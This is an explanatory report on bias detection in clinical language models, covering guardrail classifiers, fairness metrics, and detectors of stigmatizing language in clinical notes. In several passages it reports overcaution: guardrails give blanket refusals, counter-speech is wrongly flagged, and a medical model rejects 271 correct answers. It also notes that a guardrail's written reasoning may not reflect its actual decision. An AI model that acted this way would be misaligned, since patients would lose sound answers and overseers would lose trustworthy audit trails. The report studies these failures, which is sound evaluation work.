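# Detecting bias in healthcare language models: guardrail classifiers, fairness measures and their limits

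## Clinical language models, guardrails and the meanings of bias

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write text, such as an answer to a question. Hospitals, insurers and patients now use these models for medical work. The models sometimes describe or advise patients differently according to race, sex, income or another trait that should make no difference. Bias detection in this field means finding those cases, either before a hospital starts using a model or while the model is running.

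Other models do much of the work of detecting bias in healthcare language models. A guardrail classifier is a separate model that checks whether a prompt or an answer breaks a stated policy. Some include a check for social bias, which their policies define as text that expresses prejudice against people because of their identity or characteristics. It is harder to tell whether that check finds what a doctor or a patient would call bias, partly because people use the word to mean quite different things.

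### Where the models work

Patient chat is the most widespread use. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, a company figure that covers everything from lab results to exercise routines. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among Hispanic adults, 39% use chatbots for health, as do 35% of Black adults and 29% of White adults. A chatbot that gave Hispanic or Black patients worse advice would therefore fail groups that are somewhat more likely than White patients to use one.

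Chatbots already do some triage, which means deciding whether someone needs a doctor and how soon. In March 2026, Hartford HealthCare, a hospital system in Connecticut, added a chatbot called PatientGPT to its patient portal. It answers from the patient's own medical record and refers them to a virtual clinic when a visit seems necessary. The pilot was still small in May, with nearly 400 conversations, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Consumer products give the same kind of advice to far more people. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which found that the tool may fail to send users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

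Hospitals use language models most often for paperwork. "Ambient" tools listen to a visit and draft the clinical note for the clinician to review. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that by June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest electronic health record system, had adopted such a tool or were installing one. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system was one, so the share of hospitals using the tool daily was probably lower. Decision support, where software suggests a diagnosis or treatment, is less common. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports an American Medical Association survey in which 17% of physicians said they use AI to assist with diagnosis, and 30% said they use it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The survey covered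 all types of AI, including language models.

### The path of a message

When a patient types a question into one of these chatbots, an input filter reads it first and may block it. If the question passes, the main model writes an answer. An output filter then reads the answer, often together with the question, and either releases it or holds it back.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison by a firm that tests AI models, assigns the input filter to jailbreaks (messages written to trick the model out of its rules) and attempts to extract personal data. Blocking these early also saves the cost of running the main model. The output filter is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Many products have only one of the two filters. The output filter matters more for bias, since a patient who asks about chest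 pain has usually typed nothing prejudiced.

*ECHO* (2026) describes a health assistant that a clinic can run on its own machines. The assistant first checks every incoming message against three pattern-matching rules, which together take less than a millisecond. The rules look for jailbreaks, requests unrelated to health, and signs of crisis, such as the name of a medication close to a word about self-harm. A match stops the message immediately, and a crisis match also brings up the patient's emergency contacts. Messages that pass the rules go to a small neural network meant to catch harder cases, in which the message is clinically dangerous but contains no alarming words.

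*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) placed three general-purpose guardrails in front of several models to screen high-risk medical questions. Blocked questions received a standard refusal, even though the main model alone could often have declined in a way that fitted the patient's situation. This happened with more than one guardrail, and the paper treats it as a general limitation of input-only filtering.

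*CareGuardAI* (2026) gives each draft answer two risk scores, one for clinical safety and one for hallucination (fluent but made-up content), and releases the answer only when both are 2 or lower. On 200 test items, the system released 39% of answers with scoring alone and 99.5% with a controller added. The same two scores determine both release and measured success, so the 99.5% figure shows that the answers met the system's own thresholds but doesn't show that they were safe. Other designs involve a person. According to the trade publication HIT Consultant, Amazon's Health AI uses separate agents to review conversations as they happen and hand the patient to a clinician when they detect an emergency or clinical uncertainty.

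A guardrail classifier returns at least a label, safe or unsafe. Some classifiers return a yes-or-no score against a criterion that the customer writes, some name the category of policy that the text breaks, and some write out their reasoning before the verdict. If the output is a number, whoever deploys the classifier chooses the threshold above which an answer is flagged. *Granite Guardian* (2024) introduced IBM's guardrail model, which treats social bias as a separate risk and checks for it in both prompt and response. Other category lists address bias less directly. NVIDIA supplies a list of 23 categories with one safety model, reproduced by Artificial Analysis, that includes identity hate, harassment and unauthorized advice, but none of the categories names advice that varies with the patient's race or sex.

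### How a detector errs

A detector can flag an acceptable answer, and the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags is its false positive rate. It can also miss a biased one, and the share of biased answers that it misses is its false negative rate. (Much of the literature reports recall instead, the share of biased answers that the detector catches, which is one minus the false negative rate.)

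For a nurse or a compliance officer, the chance that a given alert is right is the detector's positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. The false positive and false negative rates alone don't determine this value, because it also depends on how common bias is among the answers the detector reads. As an example, a hypothetical detector with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% reads 10,000 answers, 7% of which are biased. The 7% comes from ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot whose test set is roughly 7% toxic. It is not an estimate of how often clinical answers are biased.

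| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Acceptable answers | 465 | 8,835 | 9,300 |
| All answers | 1,095 | 8,905 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value here is 630 / 1,095, or 58%. If only 1% of the answers were biased, the same detector would raise 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall to 15%.

F1 is the score that most comparisons of guardrails lead with. It is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and recall, and it can be worked out directly from the counts:

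F1 = (2 × rightly flagged) / (2 × rightly flagged + wrongly flagged + missed)

The F1 score for the table is 1,260 / 1,795, or 0.70. At 1% prevalence it is 0.26. An F1 score therefore depends partly on how common unsafe prompts are in the test set. Artificial Analysis averages F1 over three sets, including ToxicChat and XSTest, a hand-built set in which 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. With its error rates unchanged, the imaginary detector would score about 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. To predict how a product would perform on its own wards, a hospital needs the two error rates and some idea of how often bias occurs there. The published comparison also scored only prompts, with the slot for the answer left empty, so it does not measure the screening of answers, where clinical bias would mostly appear. NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared, was a partner in the work.

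The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Artificial Analysis advises that clinical tools should catch more problems and accept extra false alarms, because a single miss can be unacceptable. That is sensible for a lethal dose, but the case is weaker for bias. A false alarm withholds or delays an acceptable medical answer, and staff who see five or six false alerts for every real one will probably stop reading them.

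### Three things called bias

All of this assumes that someone can tell which answers are biased. In practice, the word "biased" covers at least three different faults.

One kind of bias is demeaning or stereotyped wording. In medical records, much of this is stigmatizing language, which casts doubt on, blames or belittles a patient. A mild example is a note that a patient "claims" to be in pain, where "reports" would do. Models also produce stereotypes when they invent patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a study by Zack and colleagues in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, wrote vignettes, the short patient cases used to test clinicians or models. The patients in these vignettes were stereotyped, and their demographics did not match those of people who actually have the conditions.

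A polite sentence can also state a false belief about a group as fact, such as the belief that Black people have thicker skin than White people. Omiye and colleagues, whose work Young and Matthews also summarise, asked four commercial models from 2023 nine questions about race-based medical misconceptions, five times each. Every model repeated some debunked race-based medicine, and the answers varied between repetitions. The tone of such an answer doesn't reveal the error, so a reader needs medical knowledge to recognise it.

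A model can also show bias by recommending different care for patients with the same symptoms and test results, even though each recommendation might look reasonable on its own. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review of 24 studies, gives the example of GPT-4 recommending advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups than for patients of European descent.

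A measured difference of this kind is a disparity, whether or not anyone can justify it. Some disparities are medically appropriate, as when doctors ask women of childbearing age, but not men, for a pregnancy test before certain scans. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, accordingly counts as bias only those systematic differences between groups that clinically or operationally relevant factors do not justify. This definition is reasonable for people who test hospital software, but they still have to judge which differences are justified, and they cannot do that by counting outputs.

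These examples are also fairly old. Omar and colleagues reviewed studies up to July 2024 and found bias in 22 of 24, though they warned that journals publish negative results less often. Young and Matthews describe the evidence since then as mixed and dependent on the generation of model. There is still reason to expect bias, because language models learn from what people have written, including a great deal about, and from within, a health system that treats patients unequally.

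Pain care is the best-documented case. Pain has no objective marker, so treatment depends on how a clinician reads the patient. Young and Matthews review research showing that racial and ethnic minority patients receive less treatment for pain than non-Hispanic White patients in emergency departments, after operations and in cancer care. Hoffman and colleagues found part of a mechanism. Half of the White medical students and residents they studied accepted false claims about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who accepted them rated a Black patient's pain as milder and recommended less accurate treatment. A language model might repeat beliefs of this kind. The evidence on sex is less uniform, but in one emergency department where men and women reported similar pain, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men.

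It is fairly well established that a model can pick up such a pattern from text. On Q-Pain, a set of pain-management cases, GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed significant differences in treatment between race-and-gender groups. Both models predate the additional training that developers now use to teach models to follow instructions and handle such traits with care, so training on text alone was enough to produce the differences. The result does not show whether the later training removes the pattern or only keeps it out of the model's wording.

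People who try to detect bias in clinical language models define it in one of three ways. Some think bias is visible in a text, so a reader or a classifier trained on enough examples can recognise it in a single answer. Others define it as a difference in how a model treats groups of patients, which appears only when someone compares many answers. Others define it as a harm, which people who know the medicine and the patients concerned have to judge.

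## The view that biased text can be recognised, and how general classifiers do it

People recognise biased text every day, often from a single sentence. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an IBM paper on detecting social bias, gives the example of someone who doesn't want to hire a babysitter because the babysitter has facial scars. The sentence contains no slur or insult, but most readers can see the prejudice from it alone. If people can do this, a classifier trained on enough labelled sentences ought to be able to do it too.

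The practical case for this view is also strong. A guardrail classifier can check each answer before the patient sees it. Comparing groups of patients requires many answers, and in a running service most patients will have read theirs before anyone makes the comparison. The classifier doesn't need to know the patient's race or sex, and a small one costs very little to run. It also records each answer, the criterion and the score, so a compliance officer can review them months later.

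### From a written policy to a threshold

Developers begin with a written definition, because the people who label the examples need to know what to look for. For its Granite Guardian models, IBM told annotators that bias meant "prejudice against a group based on identity or characteristics" and gave one example, someone who doesn't want to hire an "orange" person.

People then label examples as biased or acceptable. Developers usually have several people label the same text, since a classifier can't learn a distinction its annotators disagree on. Labelling by hand is slow, and the public datasets consist largely of posts and comments between people, which don't read much like a chatbot's answers. Developers therefore add synthetic examples, which they prompt another language model to write.

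Developers then fine-tune an existing language model. A training program runs the model on each labelled example and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its labels come closer to the human ones. Developers hold back some labelled examples to test the fine-tuned model.

Finally, someone sets the threshold. Lowering it catches more biased answers but also flags more answers that are acceptable. In *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, a tutorial for programmers, Eisele (2026) recommends using tests to calibrate the threshold for each policy. This makes sense because a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing for bias as for violence.

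### IBM's detector and the use-mention distinction

IBM's first social bias detector went wrong because of its training examples. The company fine-tuned BERT, an older Google model better suited to labelling text than writing it. With about 110 million parameters, the detector was small enough to run without a graphics processor. Its 27,113 training examples came from four public collections: implicit hate speech, remarks about identity groups, online comments that attack someone's identity, and old newsgroup messages, which IBM added mainly as examples of harmless text.

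The detector's best F1 score was 0.987, on the online comments. IBM had kept only comments rated high for identity attack, so that test had no harmless text to flag by mistake, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 1. On a test set containing only harmless text, the detector's accuracy was 67.6%, so it wrongly flagged about a third of the items.

To find the cause, three of the researchers hand-labelled answers from Llama 2, a chat model made by Meta. They found that Llama 2 often wrote "It is not accurate to say that" and then repeated a stereotype, which the detector flagged. They had first suspected a broader problem, that the detector, having learned from human writing, couldn't cope with a chatbot's long, evasive answers.

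Linguists and philosophers call the relevant difference the use-mention distinction. A person who says "nobody can trust someone with schizophrenia" is using a stereotype, while a person who says "it is a harmful stereotype that nobody can trust someone with schizophrenia" is only mentioning it. The two sentences share most of their words, so a classifier that relies heavily on vocabulary will treat them alike.

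A good health chatbot has to mention stereotypes fairly often. If a patient asks whether Black people have thicker skin, the chatbot should say no, and it can hardly do so without repeating the false belief. A detector that confuses mentioning a stereotype with using it would block the correction. Nagireddy and colleagues add that such errors can silence people who argue against prejudice, including those it hurts most.

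To measure the problem, IBM combined two collections of hate speech in which each item is paired with counter-speech, a reply that argues against it. Nearly all of these replies mention the prejudice they answer. The combined set had 5,198 pairs, or 10,396 texts. The detector missed only 5.0% of the hate speech, but it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless counter-speech.

IBM's researchers addressed this problem by generating a large set of synthetic examples. They first prompted Mixtral, an openly available language model, for a taxonomy of social biases. The taxonomy had about 50 entries under headings such as race, gender, disability, age and class. It covers prejudice over mental illness and body size, both common in medicine, but has no separate entry for addiction. For each entry, the researchers repeatedly prompted Mixtral for pairs of statements on the same subject, one biased and one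 unbiased. Both statements in these contrastive pairs concern the same group, so a classifier can't tell them apart by the group they name. Mixtral produced almost a million pairs in about a day, and just over 300,000 individual samples remained after duplicates were removed.

Nobody had to label these samples, because whatever Mixtral wrote in the "biased" slot counted as biased. This saved a lot of work, but it also meant that the detector's standard of bias came from Mixtral's output. Nagireddy and colleagues treat the unbiased statements as mentions, though some of their examples fit that description loosely. The unbiased counterpart to the statement about schizophrenia includes the claim that people with the condition can be trustworthy "with the right treatment and support". This doesn't mention the stereotype in order to reject it, and a patient might reasonably object to the suggestion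 that their trustworthiness depends on treatment and support.

The researchers then joined two models in what they call a cascade. The original detector checks each text first and passes those in which it finds no bias. A second model, which IBM trained only on the synthetic data, classifies the remaining texts by whether they use the prejudice or mention it, and the cascade flags only those that use it. The table compares the cascade with each model alone and with Llama Guard, Meta's much larger guardrail model, on the 10,396 texts.

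| Detector | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector, human-curated data only | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Same design, about 1,000 synthetic examples only | 43.3% | 9.4% |
| Same design, full synthetic data only | 36.6% | 4.1% |
| Cascade of the original and the full synthetic model | 32.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama Guard, 7 billion parameters | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama Guard 2, 8 billion parameters | 1.8% | 16.6% |

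Most of the improvement came from the new data. About a thousand contrastive examples reduced false alarms more than 27,000 examples from the public collections did, and the full synthetic model alone did nearly as well as the cascade, with half the misses. The cascade always misses at least as much bias as its first model alone, because its second model can withdraw flags but not add them. On a smaller set of 180 texts, the share of hate speech missed rose from 18.9% with the original detector to 33.3% with the cascade, so the cascade may miss more bias than the main result suggests.

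All of IBM's detectors missed less hate speech than Llama Guard 2, as IBM points out, but the older Llama Guard beat the cascade on both kinds of error. The better argument for IBM's design is that a clinic could run the cascade on an ordinary computer, though slowly, whereas the Llama Guard models need a graphics processor and took several hours to work through the test set even with one.

The test labels are also debatable. One text that Llama Guard 2 flagged and the cascade passed argues that children with Down syndrome develop better among other children and "would be a burden to society if isolated". The test counted the text as harmless because it was counter-speech, which made the flag an error, but some parents would agree with the flag.

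### Granite Guardian

IBM released the first models of its next guardrail, *Granite Guardian*, in late 2024, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. IBM fine-tuned them from its general language models, so they take a plain-language definition as input along with the text. The definition of social bias covers systemic prejudice against groups with a shared identity, often arising from stereotypes, and includes behaviour that may "unfairly favor or disfavor certain groups". That wording could cover unequal care, though the classifier still processes only one conversation at a time.

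Three people independently labelled each item that IBM sent out for annotation. The first batch had 7,000 prompt-and-answer pairs, with prompts from a public collection that the AI company Anthropic had assembled to train models to be harmless. IBM then ran an early version of the classifier on unlabelled material and sent annotators the 1,000 items on which it was least certain, a sensible use of a limited labelling budget. About 2,000 more items were synthetic.

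Annotators agreed closely on bias, at 0.87 for both prompts and answers. This is some of the better evidence that people can recognise bias in a text, but the paper doesn't name the statistic it used. If the figure is simple percentage agreement, it will be high for any rare category, because annotators agree on all the items without it. The paper lists 18 annotators, all in the United States. Two had a master's degree in epidemiology or public health, and the list shows no clinical qualifications. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether doctors or patients would agree on a medical answer.

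The classifier's score comes from how language models produce text. Before it writes each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Granite Guardian's instructions require it to answer "Yes" if the risk is present and "No" if it isn't. The program takes the 20 most probable first tokens, adds up the probabilities of those that contain "yes" in any spelling, and does the same for "no". If Y and N are the two sums, then

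risk score = Y / (Y + N)

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10 and "No" 0.30. Y is then 0.60, N is 0.30, and the risk score is 0.67. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the program flags the text. A hospital that wanted fewer false alarms could raise the threshold to 0.8, and this text would pass. The score measures how likely the model is to write "Yes" rather than "No" next, so a score of 0.67 doesn't guarantee that two thirds of such texts are biased. A hospital would have to check that against its own labelled answers.

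The paper measures how well the models detect harmful content in general. It gives no separate accuracy for social bias, on the grounds that the field hasn't settled on standard tests for the narrower categories. The 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.758 across the public test sets, ahead of the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models in the comparison, but that score doesn't measure how often it catches biased answers.

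These models are now two years old, and the newest version, Granite Guardian 4.1, came out in April 2026 with 8 billion parameters. Its model card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, reports an F1 of 0.79 on general safety tests, compared with 0.81 for the preceding version, 3.3. The model can now write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but this did not improve its F1 on the safety tests, which was 0.78 with reasoning. IBM Research also warns that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, which could make it unreliable as an audit trail. The company trained and tested the model only in English.

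Version 4.1 mainly improves at applying criteria that users write themselves. IBM measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on items that meet a criterion and its accuracy on items that don't, so guessing scores about 0.5. On a test with several mechanical rules per item, such as whether an answer ends with a particular word, the score rose from 0.458 to 0.844. On another test, where people had judged whether answers met each requirement, the score was only 0.706. A criterion such as "the answer treats the patient's pain as less believable because of who they are" is probably harder to apply than those in either test.

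### Judges that read a written policy

A hospital with no labelled examples can use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade or label another model's output. Cloud APIM's *Racial Bias* documents a simple product of this kind, which sends each message to a second language model with a fixed prompt. The prompt lists six patterns, including stereotyping, microaggressions and "racialized expectations". Customers can apply it to the patient's message, the answer or both. One of the six patterns is unequal treatment, but the product defines this as suggesting that one racial group is superior or inferior to another, so a polite answer that offers a Black patient weaker pain relief would not match it.

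Broad criteria can also catch ordinary medical language. Guardrails AI offers a bias check for model output. In its example code, which sets the threshold at 0.9, "The movie was great" passes and "Why do men think that movie was great?" fails. A chatbot's follow-up question about why men have heart attacks earlier than women has much the same form, but is a valid medical question. The example doesn't show that the check would reject this question, but a hospital should test such sentences before turning the check on.

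OpenAI has trained a language model for this kind of judging. The model, gpt-oss-safeguard, was released in October 2025 for anyone to download. It takes a written policy and a text, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Users can edit the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to word a policy and how long to make it. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, OpenAI recommends the approach when a harm is new or changing, when it is too subtle for small classifiers, when labelled examples are scarce, and when speed matters less than a verdict with an explanation. Clinical bias meets at least two of these conditions, because it is too subtle for small classifiers and labelled examples are scarce.

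OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores on ToxicChat of 79.3% for the larger version (about 120 billion parameters) and 79.9% for the smaller one (20 billion). Granite Guardian 4.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 78% on ToxicChat, although the two companies may have prepared the data differently. On OpenAI's test with multiple policies, the larger version's accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from a policy, and that the reasoning takes considerable time and computing power.

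Large general models seem to be better at telling the use of hateful language from the mention of it. On the set of 180 texts, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the counter-speech and missed 20.0% of the hate speech. IBM took these results from an earlier study. IBM's own cascade wrongly flagged 32.2% and missed 33.3%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model would probably do better.

Some products combine the two approaches. Dataiku's *Bias Detection* describes a guardrail in which a small specialised model reads every message first. Dataiku says this model has a "significant false positive rate", and it lets customers add a language model that confirms or rejects each flag. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar arrangement for messages about biology and self-harm in the company's own products. Small, fast classifiers flag potentially relevant messages, and a larger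 reasoning model reviews them. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. A clinic is unlikely to devote that much to screening for bias alone.

Checking every answer with a classifier may also take too much time or computing power. IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks, where moderate speed is enough. For tighter limits, it suggests a model with only 38 million parameters, but that model detects hate, abuse and profanity, which a health chatbot's answer will rarely contain even when it is biased.

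### What a flag is worth when bias is rare

When 1% of 10,000 answers are biased, the hypothetical detector described earlier raises 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. The same calculation works for any detector. If b is the share of answers that are biased, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate, then

positive predictive value = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

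If 1% of answers are biased, more than half the flags are right only when the share of biased answers the detector catches is more than 99 times its false positive rate. A detector that catches 90% of biased answers would therefore need a false positive rate below 0.91%.

Published guardrails fall far short of this. *Granite Guardian* reports that, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%, no model in its comparison caught more than 32% of harmful content. The table applies the paper's results for IBM's 8-billion-parameter model to the 10,000 answers and also includes the hypothetical detector, both alone and with a second model that checks its flags. For the second model, the table assumes the same performance as in IBM's cascade on counter-speech, where the second model upheld about 96% of correct flags and 40% of false ones.

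| Detector | Biased answers flagged, of 100 | Acceptable answers flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 90% caught, 5% false positives | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| The same, with a second model to confirm | 87 | 196 | 31% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 10% false positives | 68 | 990 | 6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 1% false positives | 29 | 99 | 23% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 0.1% false positives | 7 | 10 | 42% |

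Adding a second model doubles the share of flags that are correct while missing few additional biased answers, which explains the appeal of two-stage products. Raising the threshold on a single model also increases that share, but at the strictest setting the model misses 93 of the 100 biased answers. The Granite Guardian figures are for the 2024 version and cover harmful content in general, so they only roughly indicate how well a current model would detect bias. The 1% rate of openly prejudiced answers is also an assumption. If the rate were 0.1%, which seems quite possible for a modern chatbot, the hypothetical detector would flag 9 of the 10 prejudiced answers along with about 500 acceptable ones.

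The harm from false flags depends on how the system handles flagged messages. Dataiku's product can block the message, record it for later review, or ask the main model to rewrite its answer. Blocking would withhold acceptable answers from 495 patients. If messages were only recorded, false flags would not affect patients directly, but reviewing all 585 flags at one minute each would take almost ten hours, and 90 people would already have read a biased answer. Rewriting looks like the best compromise for a chatbot, because a false flag would then cause only a short delay, provided that the new answer is medically as good as the old one.

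A hospital can learn how many of its flags are wrong by reading them, but finding the biased answers that the detector missed is much harder. In this example, 10 biased answers are among the 9,415 that passed, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of the passed answers at random would expect to find about one biased answer.

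## Bias detectors built for medical text

A chatbot's medical answer can be biased without containing anything that a general guardrail would treat as prejudice. For example, laboratories long used formulas that adjusted estimates of kidney function for race, and a model trained on older textbooks may repeat the adjustment in neutral clinical language. Only a reader who knows the current guidance would object, and most of the people who label examples for general guardrails have no medical training.

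The reverse problem, flagging harmless text as biased, is just as common. Sickle cell disease is more frequent among people of African descent, so a doctor may have a good reason to record a patient's ancestry. Age, sex and pregnancy change which drugs are safe. A classifier that associates such words with prejudice will flag a lot of ordinary medical text.

Clinicians also have their own ways of belittling patients in notes, such as calling someone "noncompliant" or a "difficult historian", meaning a patient who gives a poor account of their own illness. Neither phrase resembles the hate speech and online comments that general classifiers are trained on, so a detector for clinical notes needs examples labelled by clinicians.

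### Stigmatizing language in clinical notes

Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained classifiers on clinicians' notes from Mount Sinai in New York. One aim was to find biased passages in the text used to train medical language models, so that the models don't learn to write the same way. A hospital could also run such a classifier on draft notes from its ambient tools.

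The researchers started with 62 terms that earlier studies had linked to stigma or to favourable treatment, called "privileging". They left out terms for particular social groups, so the list contains words like "lazy" and "angry" but no ethnic labels. Four people with clinical backgrounds rated each term, and 55 terms stayed on the list. The raters agreed 80% of the time about whether a term was stigmatizing, but only 48% of the time about whether it was privileging.

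The team then searched the notes from nearly 18,000 deliveries for these words, took a 200-character passage around each match, and sampled 1,015 of the passages. Three clinicians labelled the passages "stigmatizing" if the word expressed a negative judgment of the patient, "privileging" if it expressed a positive one, whether or not the praise was fair, and "neutral" if it referred to someone else or came from standard template text. They agreed closely on the 100 passages that all three labelled, scoring 0.86 on a scale that corrects for chance.

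The labels depend heavily on context. "Difficult" was neutral in a note about a difficult extraction of a baby, but stigmatizing in "He was a difficult historian given underlying history of severe alcohol abuse". Even "happy" appeared under all three labels. More than half of the passages found by searching for words were neutral, so a simple word search would raise many false alarms.

The researchers compared two ways of getting a language model to apply the labels. They either prompted it with written instructions, sometimes adding a few examples, or fine-tuned it on about 600 of the labelled passages. The best classifier came from GatorTron, a 345-million-parameter model trained on clinical text. The researchers gave it each passage, followed by the listed word and the unfinished sentence "This sentence is", with a blank at the end. GatorTron scores every word that could fill the blank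 by how probable it is. The program then averages the scores of a few words that stand for each label and picks the label with the highest average.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three labels. The last column shows how the same classifiers did on 275 passages from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital and emergency department records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

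| Model and method | New York delivery notes | Boston notes (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| The same, told which word to judge | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| The same, with optimised instructions and examples | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Med42, 70 billion, a clinical model, optimised in the same way | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.56 |
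| BERT, 340 million, fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| GatorTron, 345 million, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning clearly works best on notes from the same hospital. GatorTron outperformed a model 200 times its size and would run on far cheaper hardware. Its clinical training seems to matter less than the labelled examples, since BERT, which had no clinical training, scored almost as well. Naming the word in question improved Llama's results the most, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in identifying what to judge.

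Most of that advantage disappeared in Boston. GatorTron's score fell from 0.957 to 0.660, a drop of 31% (the paper's text gives 44%, which doesn't match its scores). Med42, which was only prompted, scored 0.618, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. A hospital that bought the New York classifier without testing it locally could end up with a tool that performs little better than a model with a well-written prompt.

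Landi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the change of medical specialty. When they trained on the Boston notes, which cover many specialties, and tested on the New York ones, the score fell only from 0.80 to 0.71. Their explanation is reasonable, but the study can't separate the effect of specialty from that of hospital, because all the New York notes come from one specialty. The sampling probably contributed as well. Thirteen of the 55 listed words never appeared in the New York notes, while the Boston test contained five passages for every word. Nearly a quarter of the Boston passages therefore centred on words for which the classifier trained on the New York notes had no examples.

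Two limits would remain even if the scores carried over. First, the method reads only passages that contain one of 55 listed words. It would miss a note that a patient "says it hurts but was laughing on the phone", which casts doubt on the patient's pain, unless the passage also included a listed word. Second, only clinicians supplied the labels. US patients can now read their own notes, and they may well object to wording that a clinician considers neutral.

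### LingSante MedGuard and its benchmark

A classifier that labels passages in notes can't be used to judge whether a chatbot's advice is sound. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks whole answers for medical, legal and ethical problems, including bias.

The guardrail takes three inputs: the answer, its context, and an assessment scope. The context can include the patient's question, their records and any relevant evidence. The scope states which criteria apply, so the same answer can pass a check of drug safety and fail a check of ethics. The output is a label, safe or unsafe, with a written reason. Writing r for the answer, c for the context and s for the scope, the developers define the correct label y as

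y = 0 (safe) if c supports that r is safe under s

y = 1 (unsafe) otherwise

The word "otherwise" means that an answer counts as unsafe if it breaks a rule or if missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern unresolved. The definition has no "uncertain" label. This is sensible for a drug dose but more doubtful for bias, because the context will often not show whether a mention of race was medically justified, and a guardrail that follows the definition should then flag the answer.

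Other results in the report show how this kind of caution can go wrong. For comparison, the developers tested Baichuan-M2, a medical language model, on 706 answers to medical questions, 353 of them correct. Baichuan-M2 could search for evidence but never did, and it rejected 271 of the correct answers, including at least one because it had no evidence for it. LingSante MedGuard's training includes practice in searching for evidence, partly to prevent this.

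The developers classify discriminatory or stigmatizing advice under ethics, alongside breaches of confidentiality, disregard for a patient's wishes and several other problems. In the one example they give in full, a user asked how to summarise research on emergency-room use by undocumented immigrants. The answer sensibly discussed barriers to ordinary care, but added that "some of it may also reflect an inherent tendency in the group". The untrained 4-billion-parameter model passed the answer as evidence-based, while the trained guardrail flagged that clause as stigmatizing. The developers chose the example because only the trained model was right, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A general filter could easily miss this kind of bias because the rest of the answer is careful and polite.

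#### How the developers trained it

The developers fine-tuned a "teacher" model on medical answers with labels and reasons. They also trained six expert models on narrower skills, such as applying a written rule, checking a calculation or finding the sentence that causes a problem. They then trained a single smaller "student" model to reproduce what these models wrote.

In the last stage the student writes its own verdicts and reasons, and the teacher responsible for that kind of task scores them token by token. For each token, the training signal is

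A = log q − log p

where q is the probability that the teacher gives the token and p is the probability that the student gave it. If the teacher's probability is 0.6 and the student's was 0.3, A is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is the lower of the two, A is negative and the token becomes less likely. The hospital runs only the student, so the extra models add nothing to the cost of checking an answer.

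Training on rules seems to help with bias in particular. When the developers gave an untrained model with 4 billion parameters the relevant rule along with the answer, its ethics score fell from 80.4% to 77.5%. A version trained to apply rules improved slightly with the rule, from 88.7% to 89.0%. A model of the same size trained only on safety and compliance rules still reached 87.4% on ethics. A small general model may therefore benefit little from having a hospital's anti-discrimination policy in its prompt without some training of this kind. With 27 billion parameters, the model trained without ethics rules gained only 0.6 points over an untrained one, so larger models may need less help.

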